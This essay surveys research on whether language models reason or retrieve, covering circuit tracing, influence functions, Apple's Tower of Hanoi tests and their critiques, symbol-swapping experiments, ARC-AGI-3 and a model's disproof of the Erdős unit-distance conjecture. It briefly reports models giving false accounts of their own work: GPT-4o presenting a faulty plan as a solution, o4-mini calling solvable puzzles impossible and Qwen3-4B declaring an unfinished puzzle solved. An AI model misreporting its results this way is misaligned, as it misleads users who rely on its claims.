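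That result counts against a strong version of Kambhampati's hypothesis, since altering the 6 + 9 feature changed the last digit as expected from a general procedure for addition. But the model didn't always give the expected answer. In the original sum, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 led the model to answer 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, as if both were 6, but the model answered 91.

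The method works only if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate for 36 + 59 slipped from 92 to 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A person who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so we couldn't tell from this error which method had produced it. But an estimate that is too high could give 105, which forgetting to carry never does.

For a sum near 9,000, an estimate must be accurate to about one part in 1,800 to determine every digit except the last. So adding long numbers requires something besides these two paths to compute the middle digits. Bai and colleagues' first network also never learned to compute the middle digits when multiplying.

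### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Unlike most tasks, arithmetic has an exact procedure. To see whether the model also takes intermediate steps with facts, Lindsey and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have stored the link between Dallas and Austin as a single fact, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

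The researchers found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features that prepare the model to name a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

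They then changed the middle step by replacing the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, this change should not have affected its answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin as genuine two-step reasoning. Each step retrieves a stored fact, so the process could also be called retrieval. But the second step uses the result of the first, which makes it composition, and changing the intermediate result changes the model's answer. The model also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two steps, so in this case it both reasoned and remembered.

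Researchers found a similar result when they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the question didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem it had also represented. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell from the tracing whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

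### Which training documents affect an answer

The interventions show how a finished model uses its knowledge but not where that knowledge came from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to investigate its source. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens.

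Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical questions, for which it wrote out its steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers ranked all 5 million documents by their estimated influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

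| Questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For the slope questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. One was a piece of JavaScript code that finds the equation of a line, and another was an exam question about the formula

$$\frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}$$

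Documents of this kind were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly didn't show this pattern, since a page about Everest doesn't help answer when a library opened. The pattern was also mostly absent from a set of control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

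The table overstates the contrast somewhat. Many documents mention the height of Everest, but few contain a particular slope calculation, so an answer may be missing from the top 500 because it was rare in the sample. Ruis and colleagues checked for this and found, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but weren't among the most influential. They found only three such steps for the slope questions and equations together. The evidence that available answers had little influence on the models is therefore good for arithmetic but thin for slopes and equations.

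The sample is also only a small part of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents it missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the consistent results for slope questions support them. However, they expected a general method to draw on documents more evenly, and in the larger model the total influence was more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Their estimates also leave out attention and the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

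"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" concludes that the models it studied use a strategy that "synthesises procedural knowledge from documents doing a similar form of reasoning". This partly supports both sides of the argument about reasoning. The strategy is a form of synthesis over known material, and the procedure for finding a slope was in the training data many times. But a model that has learned the procedure can apply it to two points that no document mentions, so it reuses a method rather than a stored answer. The finding doesn't establish that the models reason independently, because the study's questions don't test whether they could find a method that no document shows.

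Influence functions also can't settle whether a model calculates with what its training documents taught it or loosely imitates them, even when they identify which documents shaped it. For example, all the answers from the smallest network in Domingos's framework depend on one training example, yet the network multiplies every input by 3. Researchers have to alter a model's activations to find out how it uses what it learned.

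### How much of a model these methods explain

The 96% figure for Nikankin and colleagues' circuit applies to short arithmetic questions that the model already gets right. Lindsey and colleagues studied a wider range of questions and report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their substitute for the MLPs doesn't fully match the original, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them. According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since worked together to replicate and extend the work.

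Several studies from 2026 still use short sums and fairly small models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran its arithmetic tests only on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, because the other models it used split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used a known circuit for adding three numbers in a model of the same size, and the researchers had to work out by hand what ten of the circuit's parts did. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle a sum written in symbols, in words or in code. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

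The gap is much wider for reasoning models. Lindsey and colleagues trace one output token at a time, and when the method works, a trained person needs an hour or two to get the overall picture. At that rate, tracing every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought would take one person five to ten years of full-time work.

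## How models do on longer and unfamiliar problems

Tracing whole chains of thought is probably too slow to be practical, so most of the evidence about reasoning models comes from their answers. Answers to ordinary questions can't show whether a model is following a procedure or drawing on a large stock of solutions, so researchers make problems longer than usual, or change their symbols and rules, and see where the answers start to go wrong.

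The two accounts predict different patterns of error. A system that runs a general procedure should do about as well when somebody renames the symbols, because the procedure doesn't depend on the names. Longer problems give it more chances to slip. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and slips are independent, it gets all $m$ steps right with probability

$$p^m$$

so its results on short problems predict its results on long ones. A system tied to known solutions should do well where its training data has many similar problems and badly where it has few, even if the problem is short. Some systems will fall in between, like Liu and colleagues' light-switch network, which calculated its answers but still failed on unusual counts.

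Networks can learn procedures that work on problems far larger than those they trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave an external memory to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, and trained them on graphs in which each node's value depends on earlier nodes. The models could then work out the values in graphs with 1,000 nodes. The gains were more limited on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the best-known dispute about reasoning models.

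### Apple's puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

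| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99.9% of moves are right | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically none |

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They wanted problems whose difficulty they could control, because results on mathematics exams are hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one. The older questions may have been in the training data.

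In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, though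 they had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that the models had probably already learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi, which is in many textbooks, so supplying it added no information. The researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got much the same result. This suggests that, at least on these two puzzles, the models mainly had trouble carrying out a long method correctly.

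### Whether steady slips explain the collapse

A model that made errors at a constant rate per move would still show a sudden collapse on this puzzle. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of a perfect solution. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. At a constant error rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time. R1's drop to zero therefore isn't evidence of a special limit.

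Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) calculate in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would still fail more than half of its attempts at the thirteen-disk Tower of Hanoi. That calculation is correct, but the same model would solve the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time, and the models in Apple's test were failing at eight disks.

The position of the first wrong move is more informative. According to Shojaee and colleagues, it typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. If the error rate per move were constant, 1% to 2.5% of moves would be wrong, and the model would fail between a quarter and a half of five-disk puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. With twelve, it made its first error before move 50, though it got past move 100 with ten. Its error rate per move therefore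 seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, which wouldn't be true of a player who simply repeated the same procedure.

The pattern could arise because short solutions are much more common on the web than long ones, or because the model tracks the disks less accurately when the list gets long. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, working on seven disks without its reasoning mode. Its first 22 moves were correct. On move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller, and it kept printing illegal moves until move 63, when it output that the puzzle was finished. Seven disks take 127 moves, and six take 63. The match may be a coincidence, but Kambhampati's hypothesis would lead us to expect an output that looks like a solution and ends at the length of a different one.

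The comparison between puzzles is weaker evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth move of an eleven-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare online. But River Crossing may just be harder, because it requires searching for a safe sequence of moves, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

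### Replies to Apple

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that Apple mistook the limits of its test's format for limits on reasoning. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One of Lawsen's points is about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens, which is within the models' 64,000-token limit, but a thirteen-disk solution exceeds it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than twelve disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before this limit, but thinks the models stopped early because the list was getting long. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping for this reason. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move 40 moves into a list of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large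 Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, and none of them cut its answers short.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Apple's test counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. He was right about this, and Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Their result still holds because the models already failed with three pairs.

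His third point is that models do much better if they can answer with a program. He asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he says he couldn't afford enough trials for a statistically strong result. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is little evidence that they could work it out themselves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

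Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a Python interpreter and asked it to get twenty pairs across the river in a boat for four. Its first method was wrong, but it simulated the crossings, found the fault, switched to a method that moves people in pairs, and produced a correct solution. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, also had Python but ran a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution. Without Python, o4-mini couldn't solve the puzzle with five pairs, and it sometimes claimed that solvable puzzles were logically impossible. These are a few sessions and not a proper experiment, but a model that tests its own plan and replaces it is doing more than reproducing a familiar program.

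Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who puts an integral on an exam already knows the result and wants to see whether the student understands it, so allowing software would defeat the purpose. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do by itself, but a test of what problems the whole system can solve should allow Python.

Critics also disagree about how much these puzzles have to do with reasoning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued that Apple's results show that even the latest models can't reliably reason beyond their training distribution. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes Sean Goedecke's objection that the puzzles test "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics needs. Goedecke's objection is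 reasonable for mathematics, where people seldom carry out a thousand identical steps. But the multiplier differs from the adapter by following an algorithm, so the puzzles are relevant to that distinction whether or not following an algorithm counts as reasoning.

### The claim about newer models

All the models Apple tested are older than GPT-5.5. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 on don't have the training quirk he blames for the collapse.

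The closest independent test is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), which tests GPT-5 Pro, Kimi K2 and other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It reports that performance collapses sharply once a puzzle needs more steps than a model can keep track of. This shows that models newer than those Apple tested still have the problem, but GPT-5 Pro is older than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't contradict Bubeck.

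His claim would be easy to test with the formula $p^m$, by measuring a new model's error rate per move with five to seven disks and calculating how often it should succeed with eight to twelve. If its results matched the calculation, the model would be behaving like a procedure with occasional errors. A high score by itself would be less informative, because developers have known about this puzzle since 2025 and could have added long solutions to the training data.

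### Sums and programs with redefined symbols

Changing what familiar symbols mean, unlike making a problem longer, tests whether a model follows the rules it is given or the meanings it learned in training.

de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, replaced the digits and signs in simple sums with other symbols and gave the models a key. In one test, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. With the rest of the key, "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" meant 34,825 + 6,071, and the right response was 40,896. They used five sums at each level of difficulty and asked each one ten times.

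GPT-4o got 94% right when the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, 82% when they were words that formed an ordinary statement, and 40% when they formed a question with a one-word answer. It never answered the question instead of doing the sum, so the words seem to have interfered with its arithmetic. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got everything right except at the last level, where it scored 94% and sometimes answered the question. In the published table, DeepSeek-R1 has the same scores as GPT-4o at the four harder levels, so one set may be a copying error.

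de Leeuw and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities. The result for o1 fits that conclusion badly. In addition, a phrase like "answer in one word" is itself an instruction, so an answer of "Paris" may come from conflicting instructions. And irrelevant content misleads people too, as the question about the stew showed.

Programs are a harder test because one misread symbol can make everything that follows wrong. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models short and long programs in a simplified version of C, together with formal rules for what each symbol does. The models had to work out the variables' final values. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". In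 another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar symbols. The researchers checked beforehand that the models could read the notation, and most read it almost perfectly.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with swapped operators. The ranges in the table cover two ways of writing the rules.

| Programs | Typical size | Ordinary symbols | Swapped operators | Unknown symbols |
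|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines, 20 steps | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% |
| Translated by a language model | 106 lines, 180 steps | 94% | 85–87% | 91–93% |
| Generated at random | 794 lines, 190 steps | 69% | 26–39% | 47–49% |

On the programs written by people, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed as a general procedure should, but other models didn't. With swapped operators, o3-mini fell from 100% to between 41% and 63%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from almost 90% to 2%. Both did much better with the unknown symbols than with the swapped operators. If following new rules were the only difficulty, the unknown symbols should have been at least as hard, so the operators' familiar meanings must have interfered.

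The randomly generated programs show that even Gemini's procedure wasn't fully general. Swapping the operators lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on the translated programs and by 30 to 43 on the random ones. Both kinds run for about the same number of steps, so the drops would be similar if the swap added the same small risk of error to every step. The random programs contain far more code and are unlike anything a person would write, and this experiment can't separate the effects of those two differences.

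Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for a record of every rule applied and every intermediate value. No model got more than 35% of these records right, even for the programs written by people. These scores are much lower than those for final values, but a single mistake makes the whole record wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a twenty-step record correctly only 36% of the time. Gemini may also have found the final values by a shorter method than applying the rules it was given.

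### New grammars and automata

In computer science, a grammar is a list of rules for building strings. If S can become A B, A can become "x y" and B can become "z", the grammar generates "x y z" but not "y x z". *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated 200 random grammars with up to about 500 branching rules like the one for S, and asked eight models whether given strings followed the rules. There are so many possible grammars that the models had almost certainly never seen any of these.

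Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4% and o4-mini scored 59.2%, but every model was close to chance on the largest grammars. The researchers ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the scores are out of date.

The models could describe a correct method, which is to build the string up from the rules or show that this is impossible, and they often carried it out on small grammars and short strings. The work required by the standard method grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols needs 125 times as much work as a string of 10. The models' chains of thought grew much more slowly, peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length, and then got shorter as the strings got longer.

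Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the responses of the GPT-4.1 models, whose written steps are visible. As the strings got longer, the models went from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string, but did so because the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. OpenAI hides the full chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers had to infer from falling token counts that those models were guessing too.

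The models had a valid procedure but stopped using it when it required a lot of work, which is a different failure from a gradual build-up of small errors. Shojaee and colleagues saw a similar drop in effort near the collapse in their puzzles. This pattern gives some support to Bubeck's explanation, since training that rewards continuing might fix a model that stops too early. But a model that kept going might still make errors.

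In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata, such as a machine that accepts a string only if it contains an even number of ones. They collected 90 problems from public sources and made 180 new ones. The paper reports that every model answered all the factual questions about automata correctly and solved between 84% and 90% of the public problems, but scored between 21% and 59% on the new problems when asked directly.

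Asking for step-by-step solutions didn't remove the errors. Hints helped models correct shallow mistakes, but often didn't help them fix designs whose parts didn't fit together. Shelat and colleagues attribute the models' success on public problems mainly to memorisation. Some of the drop on the new problems may instead be due to difficulty, because the researchers wrote some of them to combine several interacting conditions, which would make them harder for people too. A fairer comparison would also report how students do on both the public and new problems.

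### Games without instructions

The results so far come mostly from models released in 2025 or earlier. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has more recent scores. It consists of simple games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model receives. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record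 of what has happened so far.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models can't solve problems unlike those in their training data. The prompt doesn't include a game's rules, and remembering the solution to another game usually wouldn't help much. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games after the release, which would make this type of problem familiar even if the individual games were new. But a model that learns from such practice how to investigate an unknown game has learned something general, at least within that type of game.

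The network was the same with both harnesses, so the extra 37 percentage points came from how the system kept and supplied information. Some failures that look like poor reasoning may therefore come from poor record-keeping. But for a system that works in many steps, keeping good records is part of carrying out a procedure, just as a person doing long multiplication has to write down the carries.

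### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new combinations

Training a model on new types of problem with reinforcement learning might teach it to combine skills in ways it couldn't before, or it might just make the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find occasionally.

A common way to test this is to give each model $k$ attempts at a problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. A model that is right only 2% of the time will usually succeed within a hundred attempts, as in Kambhampati's account of guessing and checking. If training raises that rate to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem.

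Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, made this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. They concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at picking solutions it could already produce. One weakness of the method is that a model can reach the right number by a bad argument, which is more likely to happen at least once in a hundred attempts than in one.

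Shojaee and colleagues found a similar pattern on one set of mathematics problems but not on their puzzles. Given the same total number of tokens, the reasoning models solved medium-sized puzzles that the standard models failed even with repeated attempts. This is evidence that training added to what the models could do, though the reasoning model R1 and the standard model V3 differ in more than reinforcement learning.

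Experiments that control which skills a model starts with are more direct. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model functions that change strings of letters. A function might, for example, reverse a string or repeat its first letter. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. Afterwards, the model could handle pairs of functions it hadn't practised and longer sequences of functions than any in that training. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic skills.

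Sun and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, got a less encouraging result with mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train models on separate types of problem. The training helped a good deal with harder problems of the same type, much less with problems that required combining skills, and hardly at all with problems that needed an unconventional approach.

These findings are compatible. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model for combining functions, and each function was simple and well practised. Sun and colleagues trained the skills separately, which did less to encourage combining them, and in mathematics a model also has to recognise which skills a problem requires. It seems that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, but that training on each skill separately doesn't reliably do so. The description "only combining known skills" may be accurate about the individual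 skills, but it omits the new ability to combine them in longer sequences.

### Judging a model from its outputs

Most users see only a model's answers, and they want to know how often the next one will be wrong. Suppose a model has passed $n$ tests without a failure, and somebody drew them at random from the questions that interest them. If its true failure rate were $f$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

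$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a lookup table and a procedure.

A perfect test score limits the estimated failure rate only for questions of the same kind, drawn in the same way. Thimmaiah and colleagues used 162 programs written by people, and a model that made no mistakes on them would have a failure rate below about 1.9% for such programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost all of these right with ordinary symbols, but it failed on 31% of the randomly generated programs, a weakness that further tests on human-written programs would not have revealed, however many were run.

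To predict how a model will do on a different kind of question, a user needs some idea of how it produces its answers. A tester can learn something about this by making the questions longer, renaming the symbols or changing a rule. If errors on the longer questions increase no faster than $p^m$ predicts, users have more reason to trust the model on somewhat longer problems. If errors rise sharply when only a name changes, the model's earlier results were probably a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar questions.

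How a model finds its answers matters much less when a user can check every one. A simple program can check the 255 moves of an eight-disk solution almost instantly. At R1's success rate of 18.2%, a user with such a program would need five or six attempts on average to get a correct solution, assuming the attempts are independent.

Some answers are much easier to check than others, even for the same puzzle. If o4-mini lists a series of river crossings, a program can check them one by one. If its answer is that no safe crossing exists, the program may have to search every possible arrangement of who is on each bank and where the boat is. There are at most 2,048 arrangements for five pairs and about 2.2 trillion for twenty, so a user without a shortcut or a mathematical proof may have to decide whether to believe the model without checking.

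## Whether new mathematical proofs go beyond known methods

Open problems in mathematics seem like a good way to test whether models do more than retrieve, as long as the problems really are unsolved. A model can't look up an answer that nobody has found, and mathematicians can check its proof. But somebody may already have solved a problem that is considered open, as OpenAI learned in October 2025.

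### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that records which are still open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

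OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still wrote that it "found solutions", which can mean either working out a proof or finding a paper that contains one.

GPT-5 retrieved finished answers. This was useful because papers on one problem may be scattered across fields that use different terms, so a search for the problem's usual wording can miss them. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But the episode is not evidence that GPT-5 could have come up with any of the ten proofs by itself.

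### Points at distance one

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that nobody has been able to find in the literature. It concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among $n$ points in the plane. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give $n - 1$ pairs. A unit square grid gives about $2n$, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

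Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes 1. In an ordinary grid, a point has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight of these points. Dividing every length by $\sqrt{65}$ turns these into unit distances, so a large grid has about $8n$ pairs at distance 1.

The number 65 works well because of how it factorises in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. There, 5 is $(2+i)(2-i)$ and 13 is $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair gives

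$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$$

which correspond to the two sums. Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 splits in this way, and each extra one doubles the number of neighbours. Including 17, for example, gives 32 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. But the primes get larger, so each doubling needs a bigger grid than the one before. With the best choice of distance, the grid has about

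$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$, and the exponent slowly falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness. The best upper bound, from 1984, allows up to about $n^{4/3}$ pairs, so there was plenty of room for him to be wrong.

### Getting many factors from one prime

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) says it was a general-purpose reasoning model without special training in mathematics, and that researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians then checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The explanation below follows that version.

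The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields. A number field consists of the rational numbers, some roots of polynomial equations, and everything one can make from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of rational numbers needed to specify one of its members. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2 and form a grid in the plane. The integers of a field of degree 8 form a grid in eight dimensions, but each is also a complex number, and so a point in the plane. One can take a bounded part of the eight-dimensional grid, mark its numbers in the plane, and count the pairs that are 1 apart.

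Two of these points are 1 apart if their difference has absolute value 1. Prime factors are a good source of such numbers. The prime 101 is $(10+i)(10-i)$, and dividing one factor by the other gives

$$\frac{10+i}{10-i} = \frac{99+20i}{101}$$

which has absolute value 1 because 99² + 20² = 101². Its denominator is harmless, since one can make the whole grid finer to include it.

In the Gaussian integers, getting $f$ pairs of factors takes $f$ different primes, and their product grows quickly. But in some fields of degree $2f$, the single prime 101 splits into $f$ pairs. Choosing which factor of each pair goes in the numerator gives $2^f$ combinations, or more with powers of the factors. The grid doesn't need to become finer as $f$ grows.

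Suppose the part of the grid has $A^f$ points, and each has on average $B^f$ others at distance 1, where $A$ and $B$ are constants greater than 1. If $n = A^f$, the number of pairs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} A^f B^f = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{1+\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

and $\delta$ doesn't shrink as $f$ grows. This is the gain that Erdős thought impossible.

This could fail for two reasons. First, in larger fields, a "factor" may be an ideal, a set of numbers that behaves like a factor, rather than a single number. Mathematicians sort ideals into classes, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives a number. If there are far more combinations than classes, some class must contain many combinations. Second, the field's integers may become too spread out as its degree rises. Both problems are manageable if a quantity called the root discriminant stays bounded.

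So the proof needs fields of unlimited degree with a bounded root discriminant, and the same prime must split in all of them. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to show that towers of such fields, each containing the last, can be infinite. A tower is infinite if its group of symmetries is infinite, and by their criterion the group is infinite if it has $d$ generators and at most $d^2/4$ relations. Alon and colleagues give an example with five generators. Making the prime 101 split adds one relation, for a total of at most six. This is just under the limit of $5^2/4 = 6.25$, so the tower is infinite.

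This example gives a $\delta$ of only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened each step and raised it to about 0.014. Even that improves on Erdős's scaled grid only for extremely large sets. With $10^{17}$ points, the grid still has about $n^{1.19}$ pairs at unit distance, but its exponent eventually falls below 1.014 as $n$ grows.

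### Known ingredients and a new use for them

Number theorists could recognise almost every part of the argument. Sawin and Alon and colleagues trace the main ones.

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Dividing ideals in the same class to make suitable numbers | Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, to study the classes themselves |
| Infinite towers of fields with a bounded root discriminant | Golod and Shafarevich |
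| Making chosen primes split throughout a tower | Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna |
| Using towers to build grids in many dimensions | Hendrik Lenstra, for error-correcting codes; others, for packing spheres |

The new part was letting the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Grids from many-dimensional space are a fairly natural tool for packing spheres in many dimensions, but a much less natural one for placing points on a flat sheet. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, describes the change as fixing the primes and varying the field, whereas Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes. He says this reversal is familiar in some parts of number theory, but towers are much less common in this role.

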